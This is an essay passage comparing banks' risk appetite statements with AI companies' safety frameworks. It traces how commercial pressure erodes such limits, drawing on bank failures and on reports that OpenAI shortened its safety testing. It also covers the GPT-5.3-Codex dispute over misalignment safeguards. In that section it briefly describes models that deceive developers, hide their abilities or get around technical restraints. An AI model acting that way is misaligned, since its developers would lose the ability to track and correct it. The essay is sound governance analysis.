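# How risk appetite statements erode under commercial pressure to ship AI products

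## What a risk appetite statement is, and why AI safety frameworks resemble one

A risk appetite statement is a document in which an organisation's board sets out in advance how much risk, and what kinds, the organisation will accept in pursuit of its goals. Banks and insurers are the main users. Large banks adopted these statements after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, under pressure from the public authorities that supervise them. Since 2023, several companies that build advanced AI models have published policies that do a similar job, usually called safety frameworks. These contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the company has said it will require stronger safeguards, delay or stop. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

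Keeping to either kind of limit can cost a lot of money. A trading desk that has used up its limit must pass up profitable trades, and an AI company whose new model crosses a threshold may have to hold it back while a competitor sells something similar. The people who bear that cost have a motive to want the limit loosened, and sometimes they are right that it is too tight. Erosion means weakening a limit because keeping to it is costly, rather than because new evidence shows it was mistaken. Outsiders may find it hard to tell erosion from honest correction.

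### From the board's sentence to a desk's limit

The standard vocabulary comes from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries. It defines risk capacity as the most risk an institution can take on, with its present resources, before it breaches constraints such as its capital requirements or its obligations to depositors and customers. Risk appetite, which the institution's board chooses, is the total level and types of risk the institution is willing to take within that capacity. Risk limits are quantitative measures that divide the appetite among business lines, legal entities and categories of risk. The risk profile is the risk the institution is running at a given moment, both gross and, where appropriate, net of hedges and other protections.

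A hypothetical bank has £10 billion of capital, and its regulator requires it to keep £7 billion. It can lose £3 billion before it breaks that rule, so its risk capacity, at least in terms of capital, is £3 billion. Its board writes that the bank will not take risks that could cost it more than £1.5 billion in a severe recession, which leaves the other £1.5 billion as a buffer.

Traders cannot act on that sentence, so the chief risk officer divides the £1.5 billion into £900 million for lending, £400 million for trading, and £200 million for fraud, systems failures and everything else. Within trading, the desk that deals in government bonds gets £160 million. That figure is still a loss in a hypothetical recession, and the desk needs one that someone can check every evening. A common choice is value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should stay within on a given share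 of days, such as 95 in 100. Suppose the risk department calculates that the desk would lose about 20 times its one-day VaR in that recession. Dividing £160 million by 20 gives a VaR limit of £8 million.

(The division is cautious in one respect: it adds up the losses as though every business had its worst year at once. A bank that expects some businesses to do well while others do badly can hand out limits whose sum exceeds £1.5 billion.)

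On Monday the desk's VaR is £6.5 million. By Thursday bond prices are swinging more widely, and the same bonds now give a VaR of £9 million. This breaches the desk's £8 million limit, although nobody has bought anything. The traders can sell bonds until the VaR falls back within the limit. A manager with the authority can grant a waiver, which lets the desk exceed the limit, usually for a set time, without changing it. Or the bank can revise the limit to £10 million.

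That revision adds £40 million to the loss the desk could make in the recession. The Financial Stability Board accepts such increases as long as the bank stays within its overall appetite, for instance by cutting risk in another business line or transferring an unused allowance. The VaR limit can also rise without any change to the board's sentence. If the risk department recalculates the multiple as 16 instead of 20, the same £160 million permits a VaR of £10 million.

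### Why supervisors came to demand such statements

In late 2008, supervisors from seven countries asked twenty large financial firms to grade their own risk management, and thought the grades too generous. The Senior Supervisors Group, in *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), reported that several firms admitted a gap between the risks they had taken and the risks their boards believed they were taking. Boards rarely saw measures of risk alongside the relevant limits, and few were willing to combine the separate limits into a total risk appetite for the firm. Where a risk appetite statement existed, it often included no planned response to a breach. The supervisors linked these failures to the fact that people who brought in revenue had more standing in the firms than people who controlled risk.

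For its next report, *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010), the Senior Supervisors Group interviewed directors and executives at fourteen global institutions. Most now had a risk appetite statement, though more than half said theirs had been in effect for a year or less. The report describes some encouraging cases. One firm required its board and managers to understand every risk they ran, and for that reason it left a profitable business that later caused other firms heavy losses. At another firm, the business exceeded its VaR limit at the height of the crisis and asked for a higher one. The board's risk committee refused, and its chair then spoke to the chief risk officer every week until the exposure was back under the old limit.

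These accounts come from interviews with unnamed firms, conducted after the crisis had shown which decisions were wise, so they are weak evidence that a written statement causes restraint. A board careful enough to write a good statement might have been careful without one. Some firms, usually those with less developed frameworks, could not name any decision their framework had influenced. The VaR case does show that a committee can hold a limit under severe pressure, and how one committee did so.

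The supervisors thought a framework should respond to changed conditions, since nobody can foresee every opportunity. But they warned that it stops being useful once managers keep adapting it to justify whatever has just come up, and they asked firms to document each change so that any departure from strategy would at least be deliberate. The Financial Stability Board built on this in 2013. It wanted boards to approve the statement and ensure that managers act on breaches. It also said that limits should be measurable, should not be ambiguous or subjective, and should not be based strictly on what a bank's peers do.

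### The AI counterpart

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to assess whether its models had reached them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. This is close to a promise to write a risk appetite statement. Three of the signatories had already published similar documents.

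Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, that version paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes its core as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". That phrase serves as a risk appetite, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains a table of thresholds, but since a rewrite in February 2026 the company no longer promises to meet every matching safety standard regardless of what its competitors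 do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) tracks three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a replacement for the framework was under way in August 2026.

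Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, has the same structure. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and runs "early warning" tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. It groups its responses into security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and restrictions on how people can use the model once it is available.

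A bank breaches a risk limit when its exposure exceeds it, whereas crossing an AI capability threshold triggers a requirement for adequate safeguards. OpenAI may build and sell a model with High capability if its safeguards are good enough, but releasing the model without them would be a breach. The distinction between gross and net risk fits this fairly well. Gross risk corresponds to the model's raw ability, and net risk to the danger that remains after refusals, monitoring and access controls. A company undertakes to keep the net risk acceptable, so its assurance depends on its estimates of both the model's ability and the safeguards' effectiveness, either of which can be too optimistic.

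### The six parts of a limit

Any binding limit, in a bank or an AI company, has six parts: its wording, how the risk is measured, the level, the consequence of reaching that level, who decides, and how the limit can be amended. The table compares the invented bond desk with examples from the two frameworks with the fullest public texts.

| Part | The bond desk | An AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|
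| Wording | One-day VaR on all the desk's bonds | OpenAI: a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| Measurement | A nightly calculation from past prices | OpenAI: automated tests, deeper expert studies where needed, and a judgement on all the evidence |
| Level | £8 million | OpenAI: High or Critical |
| Consequence | The desk sells until VaR is back under the limit | OpenAI: safeguards before deployment at High; at Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
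| Decision-maker | The board's risk committee, advised by the chief risk officer | OpenAI: company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |
| Amendment rule | The full board approves any change and records the reason | Anthropic: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change; the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors |

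Someone could let the bond desk take more risk without changing the £8 million limit. They could exclude the most volatile bonds from the definition of the desk's portfolio, or lower the calculated VaR by using past prices from a calm period. They could replace the duty to sell with a duty to report, or move the decision from the risk committee to the head of trading. They could also add a rule letting the chief executive amend the limit on the day of a breach, which would make the other rules optional.

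Most thresholds in the AI frameworks contain no number, so changing an adjective can move the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model can reach the High threshold for cybersecurity by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI does set numerical scores in advance for its automated tests, to indicate that a model may be near a threshold, but the final determination also draws on what the company calls "holistic judgment". Bank supervisors would call such limits subjective, though it is hard to see how an AI company could write objective ones at present.

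### Where the comparison with banks is weak

A bank counts its losses in money and has long records of them. If the bond desk's VaR model is sound, losses should exceed the estimate on 12 or 13 days in a year of 250 trading days. If they exceed it on 30, anyone with the figures can see that something is wrong with the model. No AI company can check an estimate of catastrophic risk this way. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that some of the harms it guards against have never occurred. Its staff test what a model can do and infer what somebody might do with it. The tests give only a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail, in advance, which evaluations will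 show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Banks measure ordinary losses well but extreme ones badly. Many of the firms that the Senior Supervisors Group reviewed in 2009 acknowledged that a VaR figure drawn from a short run of past prices does not capture the extreme outcomes they needed to plan for. The multiple of 20 in the bond desk's limit is a guess at such outcomes. For the worst cases, a bank's risk officer and an AI company's safety team both rely on scenarios and judgement, though the bank can at least check its method against everyday losses.

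Capital is probably the larger difference. The invented bank can underestimate its worst recession by half and still meet its capital requirement. Its shareholders take the loss first, though not always alone, since most of the major global institutions needed some form of assistance in the crisis. AI companies hold no comparable reserve against an epidemic, and money would not undo one. Risk capacity limits how much risk a bank's board may choose to take, but it is therefore little help to an AI company in setting its thresholds. Most of the people who would be harmed are outside the company and have no vote on its board.

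Mistakes are also harder to reverse with AI. The committee that refused the higher VaR limit could follow the exposure week by week as the traders brought it down. An AI company can withdraw a model from its own service, but nobody can recall stolen weights.

The Financial Stability Board expects a bank to discuss material changes in its risk appetite with its supervisor and to have a policy for reporting serious breaches. It also suggests that supervisors read board minutes for signs that directors rubber-stamped the statement. Anthropic, by contrast, describes its policy as voluntary. The AI companies chose their own thresholds, although GovAI points out that laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks.

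AI companies are in one respect easier to watch than banks. Banks keep most of their internal limits private, and outsiders tend to learn how a limit eroded only from an inquiry after the bank has failed. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a log of the changes, and had issued nine versions by July 2026. It also keeps the older versions on a public page, several with marked-up comparisons, so anyone can trace how a threshold changed (Anthropic, 2026). However, the log gives the company's own reasons, so a reader who wants to know whether evidence or cost prompted a change has to consult other sources.

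## How commercial pressure reaches a risk decision

A company that loosens a limit seldom cites the expense of keeping it. Outsiders can still roughly estimate that expense and compare it with what the company could lose by loosening the limit.

### What a six-week delay costs

This illustration uses invented figures. An AI company has a finished model that would earn $200 million a week. Tests show that the model has crossed a capability threshold, and the company's safety framework requires safeguards that will take six weeks to build. Waiting costs 6 × $200 million, or $1.2 billion. The company could instead release the model now, or rewrite the framework so that the release complies with it. Some customers and employees would then leave, and regulators would take a closer interest. Managers who cared only about money would wait only if they expected those losses to exceed $1.2 billion.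 In general, such managers keep a limit as long as

weekly earnings × weeks of delay < cost of being seen to break or rewrite the limit

Suppose the cost on the right is $2 billion, so the company waits. Over the next two years its weekly earnings quadruple, while that cost stays the same.

| Weekly earnings | Cost of a six-week delay | Longest delay the managers will accept |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $1.2 billion | 10 weeks |
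| $400 million | $2.4 billion | 5 weeks |
| $800 million | $4.8 billion | 2.5 weeks |

Once the company earns more than about $333 million a week, its managers will no longer wait six weeks, even if the models are just as dangerous as before and the framework hasn't changed. The cost of breaking the framework may grow too, since a larger company has more customers to lose and more regulators watching it. But if that cost grows more slowly than revenue, the limit becomes less likely to hold.

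The $1.2 billion figure probably overstates the loss from many delays, because a delay can postpone sales without destroying them. If customers wait and sales of the model also end six weeks later, the company loses little more than the interest on the delayed revenue. It loses the full amount if a competitor's better model ends those sales on the same date regardless of when they began.

The company has more reason to cut short tests that outsiders can't see than to amend its published framework, because secrecy lowers the expected cost. Suppose it leaves the framework alone and quietly shortens its tests, with a one in four chance that outsiders find out. The expected cost falls from $2 billion to $500 million, which the company recovers by saving two and a half weeks at $200 million a week.

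The inequality leaves out most of the harm an accident would do, because people outside the company would bear it. It also leaves out conscience, because some managers will keep to a limit at a loss if they believe the danger is real. The inequality describes a pressure on managers, and only evidence about a particular company can show whether they gave in to it.

### Promises, drift and habit

Managers can give in to commercial pressure knowingly or without noticing. Economists study the first case as time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. The best policy to announce is that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once houses stand on the plain, paying for defences is better than letting them flood, so the government pays. People foresee this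 and build.

A promise to pause AI development has the same weakness. When a company makes the promise, no model is near the threshold, so the company gives up little and gains goodwill and recruits. By the time a dangerous model arrives, the company has already had those benefits, and only the burden of pausing remains. The theory predicts that the people in charge will revise the limit when it starts to restrict the company, or shortly before, even if they think the risk is as serious as ever. Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are slow to change and simple enough for anyone to notice a departure.

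Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a more gradual process in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unmanageable workload and accidents. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by demanding savings, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier methods. Both pressures tend to move it towards accidents. Backup protections can hide this movement, because skipping one check has no visible ill effect while the others still work. On this account, the written limit stays the same while many people's small, sensible savings in money or effort weaken the practice behind it. An accident follows when several of those savings coincide.

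In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people came to accept such departures before the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The cause was a failed rubber seal in a booster rocket. Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage these seals, but from 1981 it did so on some flights. They investigated, judged the damage to be within a safe margin, and approved the next launch. They then treated every safe return as evidence that such damage was acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, while schedule and budget pressure shaped what seemed reasonable to them, and she rejected the popular view that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. If Vaughan is right, the analyses and signatures may all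 be in order even when a limit has eroded, and the people who signed will sincerely say that they never compromised on safety.

### Growth targets at two banks

HBOS was Britain's largest mortgage lender and a leading lender on commercial property, and it did little complicated trading. In October 2008 it ran short of cash and needed emergency loans from the Bank of England. According to the British financial regulators' report, *The failure of HBOS plc* (FCA and PRA, 2015), the bank's yearly plans called for a return on shareholders' equity of about 20%, aggressive growth, and a 15 to 20% share of every main market. The plans did not clearly state how much risk the bank would accept to reach those targets, and no effective risk measure held back the growth of lending. As profit margins on loans fell, the lending divisions kept income up by making riskier loans.

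HBOS expected 2007 to be hard for its retail business, so it planned to earn more from corporate lending, much of it on commercial property, at what turned out to be the peak of the market. In September 2007, as money markets seized up, it invoked its contingency funding plan and recognised that it had to slow its lending. But it let its Corporate Division keep lending, with an emphasis on existing customers, partly because it feared that stopping would damage its franchise. Corporate and international lending was well above plan throughout 2007, and many of the loans went to new customers.

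That fear for the franchise is direct evidence that a commercial motive affected a risk decision. The regulators had the bank's records and interviewed the main people involved, so they could trace the path from income targets through falling margins to riskier loans. They acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight, and they also blamed other factors, including a board with too little banking experience and a supervisor that failed to step in. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), in *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management and the Board"*, estimated that losses in three divisions would have made the bank insolvent whatever its funding position, which makes it hard to blame the whole failure on a panic in the money markets. The growth strategy was one of the causes, though nobody can say how much HBOS would have lost with a more modest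 one.

Outsiders did little to make risky growth expensive. Most stockbrokers' reports still recommended buying HBOS shares throughout 2007.

UBS, a Swiss bank, had risk limits and enforced them in some businesses. Its board had told the investment bank to catch up with competitors and publicly announced this goal, while keeping a conservative risk appetite for the group. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) describes the two aims as conflicting. Senior managers repeatedly refused requests for higher limits and turned down various loans to heavily indebted companies. UBS's losses came mainly from securities backed by American mortgages, many of them subprime, or made to borrowers with weak credit records.

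About half of the $42.8 billion that UBS wrote off came from "super senior" securities, the safest slices of large bundles of debt. They were the last to take losses if borrowers defaulted, and they had the highest possible credit rating. UBS held about $50 billion of them. Its risk staff treated them as adding nothing to VaR, so key risk reports left them out, and most business lines had no limit on the face value they could hold. The bank had discussed a hard limit on the size of its balance sheet since 2005, but a risk committee rejected one in March 2007, and the bank introduced hard limits only in the middle of that year. In late May, the managers of the business that held the securities were still planning growth that would have required much higher VaR limits. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article on Risk.net, noted that the trading teams sought higher limits while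 the bank's own analysts were warning about subprime mortgages. The Swiss commission added that the analysts had not expected the top-rated securities to be affected.

The commission found something close to the drift Rasmussen described. Traders pressed the risk controllers every day for quick and favourable decisions, and the controllers appeared to do their checks "as speedily and sparingly as possible". Approval of some hedges began only after the securities they protected were already on the bank's books, so the approvers were, in effect, reviewing a decision that had already been made.

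The evidence for a commercial cause is weaker at UBS than at HBOS. The Swiss commission found no sign that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for a bonus, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. It concluded that no single factor explained the losses, and it regarded the refusal to cap the balance sheet as a legitimate business judgement. UBS's April 2008 report to shareholders, as quoted by Lanka Business Online, called the way the bank had carried out its growth initiatives "a contributing factor". The two reports are not fully independent, because the commission had UBS investigate itself and then drew on that investigation.

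Neither bank's board made the fatal decision by raising a written limit. HBOS had no effective limit to raise, and at UBS the growth happened where the limits scarcely applied. A reviewer who looked for erosion only in amended documents would have missed both cases.

### How long OpenAI tested its models

AI companies can save time in a similarly inconspicuous way by testing a model more briefly before release. Most of what outsiders know about test times comes from leaks.

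The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o, which it launched that May, into one week. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week was enough to complete them but was not the best way to do them. If the employees were right about the party, OpenAI fitted the testing to the launch date, when it should have set the date according to how long the testing needed. The report is good evidence of pressure, but it does not show that the tests missed anything.

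In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time further. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023 but only days with the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and they also described the tests as less thorough. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models, which means training them further on specialised data, to check whether they could then be misused for tasks such as making biological weapons. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older and less capable models. One current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

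OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The sources also objected that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of its models, and the company replied that these were nearly identical to the versions it released.

Comparing six months with a few days is weak evidence by itself because it measures only how long people had, and a machine can run in an afternoon a set of questions that once took a team several weeks. But automation does not resolve the complaint about fine-tuning, since faster testing should have made it easier to repeat those checks on new models. The sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. They were in a position to know, but they were anonymous, and people who test models for a living usually want more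 time. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cited a similar complaint made publicly by Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. But Leike left in 2024, so he could not have seen how the company tested o3.

Competition and automation would both shorten the tests. To separate their effects, someone would have to run the old, slow tests and the new, fast ones on the same model and compare the results. Only OpenAI, or an outside reviewer with full access to its models, could do that.

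### Slower schedules in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced measures to slow development or test models earlier. None of the announcements gives the number of days of testing before release, so they cannot show whether the trend of 2024 and 2025 has reversed. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented new safeguards as a guide to the pace of model development. OpenAI acted after a security incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In September it said that outside groups could assess models during training as well as just before launch. That could give testers more time without moving the release date, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI named no partner and set no terms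 of access.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is experimental and does not set a minimum test period before customers get the model.

When the length of safety testing is fixed, nobody can cut it short by a few days because a launch is near. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposed that legislators set a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor and could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The period might have to grow because some problems in more capable models take longer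 to surface, such as those that appear only over long tasks.

Anthropic's scaling policy requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals, and Anthropic acknowledges there that this work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The company promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. In the terms of the inequality, publication makes falling short more damaging. The goals are not hard commitments, though, so the company can miss one without breaching its policy.

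In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the race to the bottom "very real" but argues that commercial forces can also favour safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If so, keeping a limit recovers some of the revenue lost to delay. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These claims come from the company's own chief executive, so they are only as strong as the examples that support them.

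In the most substantial example, Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It had decided that the next generation needed better security and alignment than the company then had, according to an essay passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

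Anthropic's six-week delay counts against any claim that commercial pressure always wins. The company had listed its shares on the stock market only eleven days before the announcement, when it might have been especially reluctant to disappoint investors. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading cannot show that investors welcomed the delay, since other news may have moved the price. It is also hard to check how much Anthropic gave up, because it measured the six weeks against its own training schedule, and outsiders have only its word for when training would otherwise have begun.

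## Vague wording and breaches without consequences

A company that finds a six-week delay too expensive can avoid it without shortening its tests or rewriting its framework. Its managers can argue that the release is within the rules if the framework's wording is loose enough, or exceed a clear limit if nobody makes them stop.

### Limits that are hard to breach

The invented bond desk is in breach when its VaR passes £8 million, and the head of trading can't argue otherwise, even if VaR is a poor measure of the danger. OpenAI, by contrast, promises not to deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. To find a breach, someone would have to know how much risk remained after the safeguards and how much OpenAI considered acceptable, and the phrase specifies neither. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient,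 so releasing a model implies that they thought so. A breach would be clear only if they released a model while admitting that its safeguards were inadequate.

A company could make a firmer commitment, such as promising not to release a model unless ten outside specialists had each spent 40 hours trying to get usable instructions for a listed pathogen out of it, and all had failed. Those numbers are arbitrary, and a dangerous model might pass, but anyone who saw the results could tell whether the company had kept its promise.

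One of OpenAI's thresholds comes fairly close to this. A model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. People could still disagree about what counts as a generation, but they could measure how long it took.

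Vague wording can be useful because a precise test chosen today may measure the wrong thing next year. A word like "sufficiently" lets experts adjust their judgement as they learn more, but it also lets people who want to release a model quickly interpret the standard loosely.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI was more tentative in its safety report, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but would treat it as though it had, as a precaution. The dispute was over what OpenAI had to do once it treated the model as High.

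OpenAI's framework lists four guidelines for a model with High cyber capability. Three cover better security controls, safeguards against misuse, and contributions to cyberdefence. The disputed one requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", but only for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that a model works against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or hiding what it can do.

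The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment, and alleged that the company had also broken California's AI safety law. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it released with the model. It interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

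The clause contains no condition about autonomy. It applies only "for large-scale internal deployment", and the neighbouring guideline on misuse applies only to "external deployment". Whoever added those qualifiers could have added one about autonomy. On a plain reading, the Midas Project is right about what a High rating requires. It would still have to show that OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale. That seems likely for a coding tool at a software company, but the clause sets no number of users or tasks that counts as large-scale.

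OpenAI's reading draws on another column of the same table, which describes the harm each safeguard is meant to prevent. OpenAI writes there that a model able to get around its technical restraints, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. If the misalignment safeguards exist to address that danger, a model that can't act alone for long may not need them. This is a sensible account of the rule's purpose, but it adds a condition from the explanation to the requirement.

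It also ties the safeguard to long-range autonomy, an ability that OpenAI had no threshold for. The framework places this among its "research categories", abilities that OpenAI either cannot yet measure rigorously or does not regard as a direct risk. The condition also partly overlaps with the High rating. A model can earn that rating by automating cyberattacks from start to finish, and a model that does so without human direction has more or less met OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. The condition makes a real difference only for a model that earns the rating the other way, by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.

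Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI's entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report whenever a model has High capability "in any of the Tracked Categories". Read literally, that would include every model OpenAI treats as High on biology. OpenAI presumably meant only those that also have long-range autonomy, since that is the subject of the entry, which lends its interpretation some support.

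The text favours the Midas Project, though OpenAI has an arguable case. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Here OpenAI drafted the clause, decided what it meant, and published that interpretation together with the product that depended on it. The same interpretation would have been more convincing six months earlier, before anyone knew which model it would allow OpenAI to release. In July, Fortune reported that experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguard.

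The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which commitments seem to give way when they conflict with shipping a model. The GPT-5.3-Codex case fits that pattern but doesn't prove it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the misalignment safeguards would have taken to build or what the delay would have cost, so the company may instead have misjudged a badly written table.

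Anthropic dealt with a similar ambiguity by amending its policy. Version 3.0, from February 2026, had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or only doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified the first meaning, which is probably harder to reach because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic described the edit as a clarification that left the substance largely unchanged, but it logged the change, so readers can see it and disagree.

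### Limits that companies expect to miss

A limit can also be so strict that nobody expects to keep it. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) found such limits when it reviewed seven large financial companies, including the country's four biggest banks. All seven had board-approved risk appetite statements. Some companies declared "we comply with all laws" or required full regulatory compliance, although they had been outside their stated appetite for long periods. ASIC's *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019) warns that such a statement can confuse or even mislead employees and regulators if the company knows it has never met the standard. It also doesn't help managers decide which breaches matter, because the company is always in breach.

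ASIC interviewed 60 directors and executives and collected more than 29,000 documents. It compared how companies treated financial and "non-financial" risks. Among the latter, it looked mainly at compliance risk, the danger of penalties or losses from breaking laws and codes of conduct. One company kept all three of its financial risks within appetite throughout 2017 and 2018. In that period, two of its three non-financial risks were continuously outside appetite and the third was close to the limit. At another company, 62% of the non-financial risk measures were outside appetite or approaching the limit in September 2018, compared with 6% of the financial measures. One of its non-financial risks had been outside appetite for 30 consecutive months.

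These boards knew about the breaches, since their committees received the reports and often discussed particular problems. But ASIC found no clear evidence in the first company's minutes that its risk committee had pushed to bring risk back within appetite urgently and keep it there. ASIC called this tacit acceptance. A board that lets a breach run for two years is accepting more risk than its written appetite allows, and employees will work to the level it accepts.

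Some directors may not have understood what they were accepting. At two companies, board members could not explain the measures attached to the compliance appetite, or understood them inconsistently. At another, the chief risk officer doubted one measure's accuracy and suggested the company would abandon it, while the chair of the risk committee defended it and knew of no such plan.

ASIC chose large firms after a public inquiry had exposed misconduct across the industry, so the seven companies do not represent business in general. It also relied heavily on minutes, which can leave out what directors said. The review does not show that revenue was the reason for delay. Several companies said their main difficulty was finding people with the right expertise. ASIC responded that a board without the staff to control a risk should consider changing the operations that create it. That would cost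 money, and few of the companies seem to have considered it. One told ASIC that it would change how it provided certain products if it expected to be outside appetite for a long time.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse had clear numerical limits on its potential losses from a single client. It exceeded them for most of a year and then lost about $5.5 billion.

The client was Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Archegos bet on share prices through contracts called swaps. Credit Suisse paid Archegos any gain on a set of shares, and Archegos paid the bank any loss. Archegos also deposited a sum called margin, which the bank could keep if Archegos failed to pay. The bank would lose money if the shares fell by more than the margin covered and Archegos could not pay the rest.

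The law firm Paul Weiss wrote Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) after the bank's board hired it following the collapse. The firm conducted more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents and other records. It found two relevant limits, both set by a credit risk department independent of the traders. The first was a $20 million limit on potential exposure, which is an estimate, at 95% confidence, of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted. The second, the scenario limit, capped the bank's loss in a hypothetical market crash at $250 million.

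Until 2019 Archegos posted margin averaging 20% on its swaps and never breached the potential exposure limit. That year it asked for better terms, arguing that a rival bank charged less, and Credit Suisse cut its standard rate to 7.5%. The bank kept the right to demand more margin or to end the swaps at a day's notice. Paul Weiss concluded that the business appeared not to have intended to use these rights, because it feared alienating the client.

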